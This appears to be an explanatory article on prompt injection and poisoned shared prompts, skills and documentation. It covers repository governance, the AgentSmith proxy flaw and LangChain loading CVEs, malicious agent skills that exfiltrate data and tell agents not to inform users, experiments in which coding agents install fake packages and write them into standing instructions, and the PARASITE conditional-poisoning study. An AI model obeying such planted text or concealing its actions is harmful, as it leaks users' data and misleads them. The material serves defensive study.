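# Prompt Injection and Poisoned Prompts in Public Prompt Repositories

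## Shared prompts and the ways they can mislead a model

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tell it what to do. Many prompts are questions that someone types once. Others are shared in public collections, and strangers load them into software that sends them to the model on every run. Anyone who can change a shared prompt can change what the model does for everyone whose software loads it.

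In a prompt injection attack, someone supplies text as input or data, and the model follows it as an instruction. A poisoned prompt is a shared prompt that someone has written or altered to make the model act against the person who loads it. Both attacks work through wording, as every useful prompt does, and neither needs a bug in anyone's code. Steering is the neutral term for using wording to change what a model says or does.

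A system prompt is a set of instructions that software places before the user's messages to set the model's role, task and limits. The user often never sees it. A prompt template is a reusable prompt with blanks (variables) that software fills in before the model reads it. An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by running commands, opening files or sending messages. An agent skill is a shared package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. The AI company Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder built around one instruction file, usually SKILL.md, which contains the skill's name, a description that helps the agent find it, and the steps to follow. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents.

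The system prompt, the filled-in template, the skill, the user's question and any web page that the software fetched reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), with labels marking the source of each part. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Text that imitates a trusted speaker therefore has much the same internal representation as text from that speaker. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token to predict.

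### Where people share prompts

Researchers were sharing prompts in an orderly way before ChatGPT existed. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for writing prompt templates and a common pool for sharing them. Each template turned entries from a research dataset into plain-language questions for a model, and the pool held about 2,000 prompts for roughly 170 datasets. A contributor wrote a template, tried it on real examples and documented it; automatic tests and other contributors checked it before it entered the pool. These steps were meant to ensure quality for research, and nobody was much worried about sabotage, but a careful repository would want much the same procedure today.

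The public collections that followed were mostly less careful. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 English prompts from 92 repositories on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and jointly edit files. The study included only repositories that were created between December 2021 and December 2023, had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), and stored prompts without program code. It therefore covers dedicated prompt collections in the early years and leaves out prompts inside applications.

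Sixty-seven of the 92 repositories were general collections. Only five of these gave any authorship, which Li and colleagues found hard to verify. Eight repositories held about 91% of all the prompts. Around one prompt in ten was an exact duplicate, and some copies sat in different repositories, so a correction to one copy would not reach the others. More than half of the prompts contained spelling errors, so a reader can't treat sloppy text as a sign of tampering. GitHub offers tools that check program code before a project accepts it, but Li and colleagues found no equivalent for the quality of prompts.

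Prompts also circulate through marketplaces such as PromptBase, and since late 2025 the fastest growth has been in skills. Counts vary a good deal with what one counts:

- Huang and colleagues found 296,051 candidate skill files in GitHub repositories active between September 2025 and April 2026.
- *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) drew on a public copy of the marketplace skills.sh that contained 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers.
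- Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, followed ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and saw it grow from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. By 14 July 2026 it had 68,096.
- *SkillsBench* (2026) gives the largest total, about 2.0 million across GitHub, marketplaces and partners in spring 2026, against 37,000 in a snapshot from that January. It removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice.

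Few people seem to be reading shared skills. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings had no star and no comment. People may have read some of these without leaving either, but a newcomer who hopes that others have already vetted a skill will usually find no sign of it. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85.06% contained wording that pointed to some privileged action, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. The detector matched patterns in the text, and a web address could be enough to trigger it, so this figure measures how many skills touch on something sensitive, not how many are harmful.

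### One prompt in a versioned repository

A versioned prompt repository is a shared store that keeps every version of each prompt and records who changed what, when and why. For example, a teacher might write a template with a blank for the school year. It would tell the model that it is a patient mathematics tutor for pupils in that year, and that it should offer a hint before an answer and check each result before confirming it. Real prompts can be much longer. Li and colleagues describe an AI tutor whose single prompt is about 1,700 words long.

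The teacher proposes the template by opening a pull request, where the repository's maintainers can see exactly which lines the change would add or remove. A reviewer reads those lines, perhaps tries the prompt on a few exercises, and asks for corrections. Once satisfied, a maintainer merges the change into the main copy. The repository stores it as a commit, a snapshot of the files with an author, a time, a message and an identifier. The maintainer tags that commit with a readable version number, such as 1.0.0, to mark it as a release. Some weeks later, a school's software loads the file, fills in the year and places the result ahead of the pupil's messages as a system prompt.

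A prompt's provenance is the verifiable record of who wrote it, who approved it and how it reached its user, in this case from the teacher's proposal to the school's software. How useful that record is to the school depends on whether its software fetches the newest version of the prompt or pins it, which means loading one exact, unchangeable version. Without pinning, the school accepts in advance every future edit that a maintainer merges.

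Most skills change little, but Huang and colleagues collected 84,200 that had more than three recorded changes each and found 750,898 related commits, or about nine per skill. Someone who carefully read the first version of one of these skills may now be running text they have never seen.

### Four attacks on the same tutor

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and the hostile text comes in through the chat. For example, a pupil who wants the answers types a message that reads like a new instruction from the teacher, and the AI tutor drops its rule about hints and prints the full solutions. Anyone who checks the conversation log can see the pupil's message.

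The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022, when Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, and the sentence itself had led the model to print a joke instead. Jon Cefalu had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI that May, according to Selvi (2022) in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives the date as 3 May. The first public victim was a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up released on 15 September to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to disclose its own instructions and make political threats.

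A pupil who means no harm might upload a worksheet from the web in which the author has hidden a line that only the model can see. The line makes the tutor recommend a paid answer service. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the tutor and the pupil is the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software approves it. Wikipedia traces the first description of this kind of attack to a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and his team. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* warns of the same risk for organisations that let a model answer questions using internal documents, and adds that an assistant with access to email or business systems can leak data or take unauthorised actions.

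A jailbreak instead targets the refusals that a developer has trained into the model. A pupil, for example, persuades the model to give instructions for a weapon. This doesn't depend on the tutoring prompt, so the same trick might work on the bare model. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, a test recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. One attack can be both, as when a line hidden in a worksheet contains a jailbreak.

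In the last case, the attack is in the tutor's own prompt rather than in the pupil's messages or the worksheet. Someone opens a pull request that tidies the prompt's wording and also changes the meaning of one sentence. The reviewer misses the change, a maintainer merges it, and it goes out in the next release. The tutor still teaches algebra well, but when a pupil asks about interest on a loan, it plays down the cost and praises a particular lender. This is a poisoned prompt, and because the harm appears only on chosen questions, it is also an example of conditional poisoning. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) study this design in system prompts of the kind people download from public marketplaces. One of their triggers is a question about whom to vote for.

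A direct injection usually spoils the conversation in which it happens, whereas poison in the system prompt can affect every later conversation with every user, as *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) emphasises. The chat logs show little sign of the poisoning, because every pupil asked a normal question and got a fluent answer. The evidence is in the lines that the pull request changed in the repository.

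### Who has the authority

The pupil's message and the hidden line in the worksheet are injections, and they work only if the model treats them as though the teacher had written them. A model that reliably told the difference would ignore both. A poisoned prompt has the school's authority because the school loads the file as its system prompt, and the model follows it as it is supposed to follow any system prompt.

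Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Websites can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. David C thinks a full fix may never come and advises designers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

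Even if someone did find a cure for injection, the tutor would go on praising the lender. It would ignore any instructions in the pupil's message or the worksheet, but the sentence telling it to praise the lender is part of its own instructions. David C lists training models to put instructions above data among the partial measures against injection. This training does nothing against a poisoned prompt, and it might even make the model follow one more reliably. Jailbreak defences don't obviously help either, since praising a lender is not the kind of thing that safety training teaches a model to refuse.

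A poisoned prompt therefore isn't prompt injection by Willison's test, which requires untrusted text to be joined to a trusted prompt. The school instead trusted a prompt that was already poisoned. In a template, injected text comes in through the blanks, while poison is in the fixed wording around them.

Skills make the line between poisoned prompts and booby-trapped documents harder to see. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenClaw places skills in the system prompt, while Pi shows the model only an index and lets it open the full text with the same tool it uses to read any other file. In Pi, the model therefore reads a poisoned skill the same way it reads a booby-trapped document. The two still differ because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

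### Prompt Commons

*Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) proposed a public, versioned, community-maintained repository of prompts for city governments, and *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) extended the case to public institutions generally. The proposal responds to the worry that one person's template can quietly become an office's default and carry that person's priorities into official work. Each entry would store the prompt as plain text, along with the group that wrote it, the place it concerns, the value it is meant to promote (such as accessibility), the terms of consent and access, and a change log. Contributors would propose edits through pull requests, and maintainers would record their reasons when they merge. How strictly they review would depend on which of three governance states the repository is in. Prompt Commons remains a proposal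 with a small pilot, for which community partners in Montréal wrote 443 prompts. The 2025 paper lists adversarial prompts and indirect injection among the risks. The 2026 paper adds that openness can itself help an attacker, and asks evaluators to treat every change to a prompt as part of the attack surface.

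## Finding where a prompt can be tampered with

The tutoring prompt goes through six steps after the teacher writes it: submission, review, storage, retrieval, variable filling, and execution by the model. Different people can interfere at each step, and a pull request shows only what happened at the start. LangSmith, for example, is a platform developers use to build, test and monitor software that relies on language models, and its Prompt Hub is a public library of prompts. LangChain, which makes LangSmith, documents how prompts move through the platform, and security researchers have found flaws at several points in that process.

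### From author to model

At submission, contributors control everything in their entry. A single LangSmith command can change a prompt's content, its description and whether it is public, according to LangChain's *langsmith.client.Client.push_prompt*. LangSmith saves the new content as a commit and can notify other software each time, so a team could set up an alert. However, LangChain's *Manage prompts* describes an option that lets a contributor skip the notification, and someone would then have to check the commits to find the change.

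Maintainers decide which changes pass review, and a maintainer who merges their own change needs no one else's approval. Some collections have no review at all. LangSmith's public prompts are user-generated and unverified, according to C# Corner's *What Is LangSmith Prompt Hub and How to Use It*. Reviewers can also miss harmful changes, as happened in July 2025 when an outsider got a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding assistant Q.

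Anyone with write access to a stored prompt can change it. By default, LangChain lets any authorised user of a shared workspace delete a prompt or move its tags. A moved tag is easy to overlook. If a school's tutoring software loads whichever version has the "production" tag, a colleague who moves the tag to an older commit changes what the tutor does without editing the text. Insiders can also edit the text. xAI blamed an unauthorised change of this kind for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok in May 2025.

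An outsider can get the same access by stealing an account. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* describes a flaw that let an attacker take over a logged-in LangSmith user's account if the user clicked a malicious link. LangChain fixed its cloud service by mid-December 2025, two weeks after Miggo reported the flaw. An attacker who used such an account to edit a prompt would leave a commit in the victim's name, so even a complete provenance record would identify the wrong person.

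At retrieval, the school's software fetches the prompt, and unless it pins a version, the publisher can change what arrives. The package may also contain more than text. LangChain's *Manage prompts programmatically* describes how to fetch a prompt together with a stored model configuration. The software then fills in the variables, which adds the pupil's words and the text of any worksheet. At execution, it sends the result to a model, and an agent may run scripts that came with the prompt.

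| Step | Who can change the text or settings | What they gain | What trace they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Any contributor | A proposed change to wording, settings or scripts | A pull request or commit from their account |
| Review | Maintainers | The project's approval for the change | A merge, sometimes with reasons |
| Storage | Anyone with write access, including a thief with a stolen key | A new version, or an old one back in use | A commit, perhaps in someone else's name; a moved tag alters no text |
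| Retrieval | The publisher, or whoever controls the delivery server | The same change for everyone who loads the newest version | None on the user's side, unless the software logs the version it loaded |
| Variables | Users, and authors of any document the software inserts | A chance to inject instructions | The filled-in text, if the software keeps it; the stored template looks normal |
| Execution | Whoever runs the model server or wrote the scripts | Sight of the conversation, control of the answers, or commands on the user's machine | Outgoing connections and changed files |

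To reconstruct an incident, a school would need, as well as the chat log, the exact version of the prompt its software loaded, the filled-in text, and the address the software sent that text to.

### AgentSmith and the hidden server

The teacher's template contained only words and a blank. A prompt on LangSmith can be a larger package, which LangChain calls a manifest. It may include the wording, the name of a model, and settings such as the address of the server that runs the model. Someone who reads only the wording could approve a tutoring prompt that seems harmless and miss the server address.

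The company Noma Security found a way to exploit that address and named the flaw AgentSmith. It became public in June 2025, when *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) and other reports described it. It scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

LangSmith's Proxy Provider feature let people test a prompt on any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. As The Hacker News explains, an attacker could use it to attach their own server to an agent and then share the agent on the public hub. When a visitor pressed "Try It" and typed a question, the question went through the attacker's server, along with any documents, images or voice recordings the visitor supplied.

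The attacker could steal the visitor's OpenAI API key in the same way. An API key is a secret code that gives software access to a paid account, so a thief could run up bills, exhaust the account's quota or reach data that the victim had stored with OpenAI. A visitor who cloned the agent into a company workspace would have copied the server setting too, and every use there would have continued the leak. According to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*, the attacker could also have altered the answers before they reached the visitor. The tutor could then praise the lender even though its prompt contained nothing about loans.

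Noma reported the flaw to LangChain on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November, more than seven months before the public heard about it. The fix included a warning for anyone trying to clone an agent with a custom proxy, and a permanent banner on those agents' description pages. Custom servers have legitimate uses, which is presumably why LangChain chose warnings over a ban.

BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes a statement from LangChain, which said that the flaw was limited to public sharing in Prompt Hub and hadn't affected its core platform, private agents or enterprise deployments. LangChain said the only people affected were "users who actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts", a small part of its user base. This wording is a little generous to LangChain, because people chose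 to try a public prompt, which is what the hub is for, and before the fix they had no warning that it was malicious. An employee who cloned such an agent would also have brought the problem into an enterprise workspace. Still, neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A security consultant quoted by Alger advised anyone who had used a malicious proxy to replace their keys and check their logs.

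### Two flaws in how software loads prompts

The AgentSmith warnings appeared on web pages, but much of the software that uses shared prompts fetches them automatically, without anyone viewing a page. About eighteen months after the AgentSmith fix, LangChain closed a related gap in the LangSmith SDK, the code library developers use to fetch prompts from their own programs. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45134 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. MITRE's official record, *LangSmith Client SDK* (2026), confirms the flaw and gives it a severity score of 7.1.

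A program can use the library to load a prompt from its own organisation by name, or a stranger's public prompt by owner and name. Older versions of the library deserialised the manifest in the same way for both, turning the stored data back into working program objects with whatever settings the publisher had chosen. OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) recommends treating a prompt's contents as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

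A malicious manifest could redirect the program's requests to the attacker's server, much as in AgentSmith, and expose the system prompt, retrieved documents and account keys. It could also supply poisoned instructions. Two optional settings increased the risk: one let the manifest create a wider range of objects, and the other let it read environment variables, where servers often keep passwords. A program was exposed if it fetched a public prompt by owner and name, an untrustworthy or hijacked account had published or changed that prompt, and nobody checked the contents before use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 2 June 2026.

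From version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript and TypeScript, the library fetches a public prompt by owner and name only if the developer turns on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Wiz's *CVE-2026-45134* lists the same flaw in LangChain before 0.3.30 and LangChain-Classic before 1.0.7, so a team should check those packages as well.

The new option is only an acknowledgement of risk and doesn't inspect the prompt. LangChain tells developers to review a prompt's contents before switching the option on, rather than relying on trust in the account that published it. The block doesn't cover prompts from the caller's own organisation. If someone at the school copies a public prompt into the school's workspace, the software will load the copy without blocking it, even if a thief with a leaked key has edited it. OSV's advisory leaves this risk to the organisation, which should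 review its prompts as carefully as its program code.

CVE-2026-34070 is a flaw in LangChain, an open-source framework for building AI applications, that lets a prompt pull in files from the machine that loads it. A prompt configuration can store part of its text in a separate file and give that file's location. Some old loading functions, including `load_prompt` and `load_prompt_from_config`, never checked the location, so whoever wrote the configuration could point to a file elsewhere on the machine and the software would read it into the prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-34070 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, confirms this and notes that the flaw exposed only certain file types.

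Those types included plain text, JSON and YAML, which hold much of what an operator wants to keep private. GCVE's *GHSA-QH6H-P6C9-FF54* (2026), a copy of the original GitHub advisory, lists cloud passwords and internal system prompts among the data the flaw could expose. An attacker could read such files but not change them. The risk was greatest for services that accept prompt configurations from strangers, such as tools for building AI applications without programming. Teams that loaded only their own configurations faced much less risk.

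MITRE's official record, *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 and includes a note from CISA that a public demonstration of the attack exists. Red Hat lists several of its products as affected, including versions of OpenShift AI and Ansible Automation Platform, so some organisations may have had the flaw without choosing to use LangChain. Version 1.2.22 of langchain-core rejects suspicious file locations by default. LangChain has also deprecated the old functions and plans to remove them in version 2.0.0.

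Everyone who loads shared prompts should install both updates, though neither removes poisoned wording such as the sentence about the lender.

### Malicious skills in public registries

AgentSmith and the two loading flaws show what an attacker could do. Skills provide better evidence of actual attacks, because researchers have searched for harmful ones on a large scale. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both mainly index skills they find on GitHub, and neither vets them.

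Liu and colleagues first used a program to search the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also read the instructions for manipulative wording that a simple text search would miss. These checks left 4,287 candidate skills. The researchers then ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container planted with fake passwords, and watched what it did with files and network connections. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious.

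Two researchers independently examined all 762 skills and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the rest were legitimate tools whose purpose involves sensitive actions, such as password managers and security testing programs. After Liu and colleagues reported the 157, the registries removed or delisted all of them.

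Within these skills they labelled 632 separate instances of harmful technique, about four per skill. The commonest were:

- downloading and running code from elsewhere (25.2% of instances)
- manipulating the agent's behaviour, for example so that it doesn't alert the user (18.8%)
- collecting passwords and keys (17.7%)
- sending data to an outside server (13.6%)

These are shares of the 632 instances, not of the skills. One attacker published 85 of the 157 skills, imitating a different brand in each, and accounts for 58.5% of the instances. The mix might be rather different in a registry without this attacker.

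Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the harmful instances in SKILL.md, the instruction file, and only 8.5% in program code. In ordinary software, a line of documentation can't do anything by itself, but an agent that reads "download this and run it" may well do so. A scanner that checks only scripts would miss most of the instances they found.

Some of the cases resemble the attacks described above. One skill sent every request for Anthropic's Claude model through an outside server, as AgentSmith did, but this skill was publicly available. Another instructed the agent to copy outgoing emails to the attacker and not to mention it. A third was a copy of a legitimate skill for making slides, identical except for three added lines, in a file of nearly 500, that sent the user's files to a stranger. A reader would probably have seen nothing wrong without comparing the copy with the original, which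 would have revealed the change at once.

### What the screening could have missed

The figure of 157 is a minimum, and the true number could be far higher. A skill that waits for a certain date, a certain kind of machine or a second session could easily show no malicious behavior for 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work.

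If that sample is representative, about 3,850 of the unconfirmed candidates contain dormant triggers. Their appendix labels this group "dormant malware". If the label is right, around 4% of the collection was malicious and the headline figure is about 25 times too low. But nobody saw these skills do any harm, and a condition in a skill can have an innocent purpose. The label is also hard to reconcile with the finding that most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but weren't confirmed as malicious were benign. The safest conclusion is that 157 skills were observed behaving maliciously and the status of several thousand others is unknown.

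Another 94,093 skills matched none of the 14 patterns, and Liu and colleagues ran only a small sample of them for comparison. The study also left out private collections and skills that people send each other directly. The registries have since grown, and a later count in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills.

The tests can also miss misinformation. To reach the two reviewers, a skill had to leak a planted password, make an unexpected connection, unpack hidden code or try to gain extra powers on the machine. A skill that gave slanted financial advice would do none of these things. The study is good evidence about theft and hijacking, but it can't show how many shared skills mislead their users.

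### Poisoned documentation in Context Hub

Coding agents also load shared text that people don't usually call a prompt. Context Hub, an open-source project introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, gives them community-written guides to programming services. Contributors propose guides through pull requests on GitHub, and agents fetch them as needed. In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a guide were poisoned, and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He develops LAP, a competing tool, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he describes his method in detail and gives the full counts.

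Shmueli wrote two guides to real payment and banking services, Stripe and Plaid. In each, he instructed the agent to add a software package that didn't exist. If an attacker had registered a package under that name, a developer who installed the project's packages would have run the attacker's code. Shmueli worked locally and didn't upload either guide to Context Hub or register any package. He ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 240 times in isolated containers, using three models of different strength.

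Haiku, the smallest model, added the fake package in all 80 of its runs and never warned the user. Sonnet added it in 35 of 80, and Opus, the strongest, never added it. Sonnet often warned about the package, but in some sessions it then added the package anyway, so a warning in the chat doesn't prove that the files are clean.

The guides also asked the agent to write the fake package into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads whenever someone works on the project. Opus did this in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs and none of its Plaid runs, and the weaker models did it more than half the time. The guide reached the agent as reference material, but once the agent copies a line into CLAUDE.md, that line becomes part of the project's own instructions, and every colleague who downloads the project gets it. The indirect injection has then produced a poisoned prompt, and deleting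 the original guide won't remove it.

Shmueli's system prompt favoured the attacker by telling the agent to look up the guides and follow their setup steps. The two guides also differed in structure, so the gap between the Stripe and Plaid results may have little to do with the services. Because he submitted nothing, he couldn't find out whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted a poisoned guide. He did find that they merged documentation quickly and sometimes approved their own changes, while several proposed security fixes waited without a review.

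## Judging how far a poisoned prompt can steer a model

People write honest system prompts to change what a model says, so a reviewer who finds that two versions of a prompt produce different answers still has to decide whether the difference is suspicious. Knowing how much well-intentioned prompts change a model's answers helps the reviewer decide.

### How much an honest prompt changes

Mushkani measured how far a prompt can steer a model in the Prompt Commons pilot, using 50 short vignettes about competing uses of streets and public space. A chat model had to give each vignette one of three labels: priority for cars and parking; priority for walking, cycling, public transport or accessibility; or a compromise, which could include postponing the decision. The model and the vignettes stayed the same while the prompt varied. The model ran at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks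 the most likely next word, so randomness can explain little of the difference in its answers between prompts.

The model chose a compromise for 24% of the 50 vignettes under a single author's prompt and split the rest evenly between the other two labels. Under prompts from the repository, it chose a compromise for 48% to 52%. That is an increase from 12 vignettes to at least 24, so the model must have changed its answer on at least 12.

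Fifty vignettes is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true share, is about 14% to 37% for 12 out of 50 and about 35% to 61% for 24 out of 50. The two ranges barely overlap, and if the prompts made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about one or two times in a hundred. The prompts therefore very probably made a difference on questions of this kind, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

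The test also can't show that the repository's review process caused the change. The baseline was one prompt by one author, and another author might have asked for more compromises. Prompts from the repository's open state, where maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content, fell in the same range as reviewed prompts. Twelve raters, two from each of six community groups, did approve more of the answers given under reviewed prompts. Their average rating was 4.35 out of 7 under the single author's prompt, 4.92 under reviewed prompts, and 5.48 when community organisations could also veto prompts. These averages are rough because each group had only two raters.

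Switching from one honest prompt author to another can shift a quarter of the answers. A prompt that a car-park operator had quietly slanted might produce the same pattern as one from a resident who likes driving, and a reviewer couldn't tell them apart from the answers alone.

### Poison that affects every answer

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai studied the crudest case, in which an attacker alters the system prompt and the damage reaches every later answer. They count two kinds of text as system prompts. An explicit system prompt, like the school's tutoring prompt, goes into the field that the model's developer provides for standing instructions. An implicit one is text in the conversation that governs what follows, such as a shared prompt that a pupil pastes in at the start of a chat. They tested the attacks on tasks that included mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language,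 and needed no jailbreak.

The harm carries over to a user's later questions. A language model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so the chat software resends the conversation so far with each new question, along with the system prompt that contains the poisoned instructions.

Starting a new chat gets rid of a poisoned prompt that the pupil pasted in, but not one built into the school's tutor, because the software loads the same file every time.

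An attacker who wanted to do lasting harm would probably avoid this kind of attack, because pupils and teachers would soon notice if the tutor could no longer do algebra. A prompt that does harm without affecting the tutor's algebra is more worrying.

### Poison that affects one question

PARASITE, Pham and Le's study of conditional poisoning, is the main attempt to measure how far such a prompt can steer a model. It assumes three actors. The attacker can send questions to the model and read its answers but can't see inside it. The platform hosts the attacker's prompt and may run automatic filters. The victim downloads the prompt, believing it is, say, a helpful history tutor, and uses it for ordinary questions as well as the one the attacker cares about.

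The attacker uses a target set, made up of different wordings of one question they want the model to get wrong, and a benign set of ordinary questions they want it to answer as before. The prompt also has to read like normal instructions and must not resemble the target question. Pham and Le estimate that making such a prompt costs about $2 per target question, which would deter almost no one.

For the main test, the researchers used trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. They prepared each poisoned prompt with only 10 wordings of its target question and 20 benign questions, then tested it on wordings and questions not used in preparing it. The main text reports 100 unseen wordings per target and 1,000 unseen benign questions. An appendix gives the same totals but also describes a procedure that would leave only 10 unseen wordings per target, so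 the test of rewording may be smaller than reported.

In one example, DeepSeek 7B was asked for the nationality of the physicist Christian Doppler, who was Austrian. Under the poisoned prompt, it answered that he was German. The prompt contained a request for precise, direct answers, a misspelling and some odd word choices, but nothing about Doppler, physics or nationality. A careful reader could find the harmful sentence in the earlier example of the tutor that praises a lender, but this prompt has no such sentence.

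The table shows how Pham and Le's prompts changed the answers. Each pair of numbers gives the F1 score under an ordinary hand-written prompt, then under the poisoned one. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (a complete match).

| Model | Target question | Benign questions | Change on benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 → 33.4 | 73.1 → 63.8 | −9.3 |
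| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 → 32.7 | 85.0 → 66.8 | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 99.8 → 27.5 | 64.3 → 45.2 | −19.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 → 28.2 | 52.1 → 44.0 | −8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5 → 34.9 | 56.7 → 50.3 | −6.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 100.0 → 32.3 | 54.8 → 49.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 → 52.4 | 68.2 → 71.4 | +3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 → 69.5 | 69.2 → 61.0 | −8.2 |

The poisoned prompt badly degraded answers to the target question on most of the openly available models. OpenAI's two models were less affected, though GPT-4o mini's score still fell by about half. Pham and Le tested only 10 target questions on each OpenAI model to save money, so those two results are less certain.

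### Whether the other answers really survive

In Pham and Le's table, every model except GPT-4o mini lost at least a tenth of its score on benign questions, and Llama 3.1 lost almost a third. The results for most models therefore don't support the abstract's claim of "minimal degradation to general capabilities".

The paper acknowledges a drop of about 20 points on Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, but the two figures have different baselines. Llama 2 13B lost 18 points compared with the ordinary prompt. Qwen2.5 7B lost 20 points compared with having no system prompt, but only 6 compared with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt, a harmless instruction to answer general knowledge questions without explanation, had already lowered Qwen's score from 70.3 to 56.7, about twice the further drop caused by the poison.

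Pham and Le used more benign questions when they prepared the prompts, and the loss stayed about the same. They conclude that the trade-off is inherent, because changing what a model says about one thing also disturbs what it says about related things. They also treat the stable scores as evidence that the attack preserves the model's general behaviour, even though the loss remained.

A maintainer who has the previous version of a prompt could probably detect a drop of 18 points by running a few hundred ordinary questions through both versions, although this wouldn't reveal which question the attacker had chosen. Someone who downloads a prompt from a stranger has no earlier version to compare. As Qwen's scores show, clumsy wording can also cause a drop, so a drop would be a reason to investigate further rather than proof of an attack.

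The clue may also weaken as models improve. Pham and Le tried the attack on versions of Qwen2.5 from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). It worked across the range, and the larger versions kept more of their accuracy on benign questions. They attribute this to better instruction-following. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on benign questions didn't fall at all, which fits the same pattern.

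### Planting a chosen falsehood

Making a model give a wrong answer about Doppler is easier than making it give one particular false answer, as someone who wanted to sell loans or sway voters would need to do. Pham and Le tested the harder task separately with 239 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They chose a false answer for each question and measured how often the model gave it. Only 10 of the questions were about politics, although the paper's opening example is a question about whom to vote for.

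Poisoned prompts worked moderately well when the model had to choose between a true and a false answer. Qwen2.5 7B's score for the false answer rose from 41.5 under the ordinary prompt to 73.0 under the poisoned one, and DeepSeek 7B's rose from 34.7 to 58.9. Random guessing would pick the false answer half the time, so DeepSeek did only slightly worse than chance.

The results are weaker when the model answers in its own words, as a tutor would. Qwen2.5 7B's score for the false answer was 62.2 under the poisoned prompt, compared with 58.6 under the ordinary one. DeepSeek 7B scored almost nothing for either true or false answers under the ordinary prompt, which suggests that something went wrong in that condition. Its score for the false answer was 47.6 with no system prompt and 56.3 with the poisoned one. The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because software matched each answer to the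 listed option it most resembled, and an answer that mentioned a false claim in order to deny it could easily match the wrong one.

Pham and Le report that, when answering in their own words, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the chosen falsehood 84% of the time and GPT-4o mini 52.5%. These figures again come from 10 questions per model, and the paper gives no score under an ordinary prompt for comparison. A later table lists most of the same numbers for DeepSeek and Qwen, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

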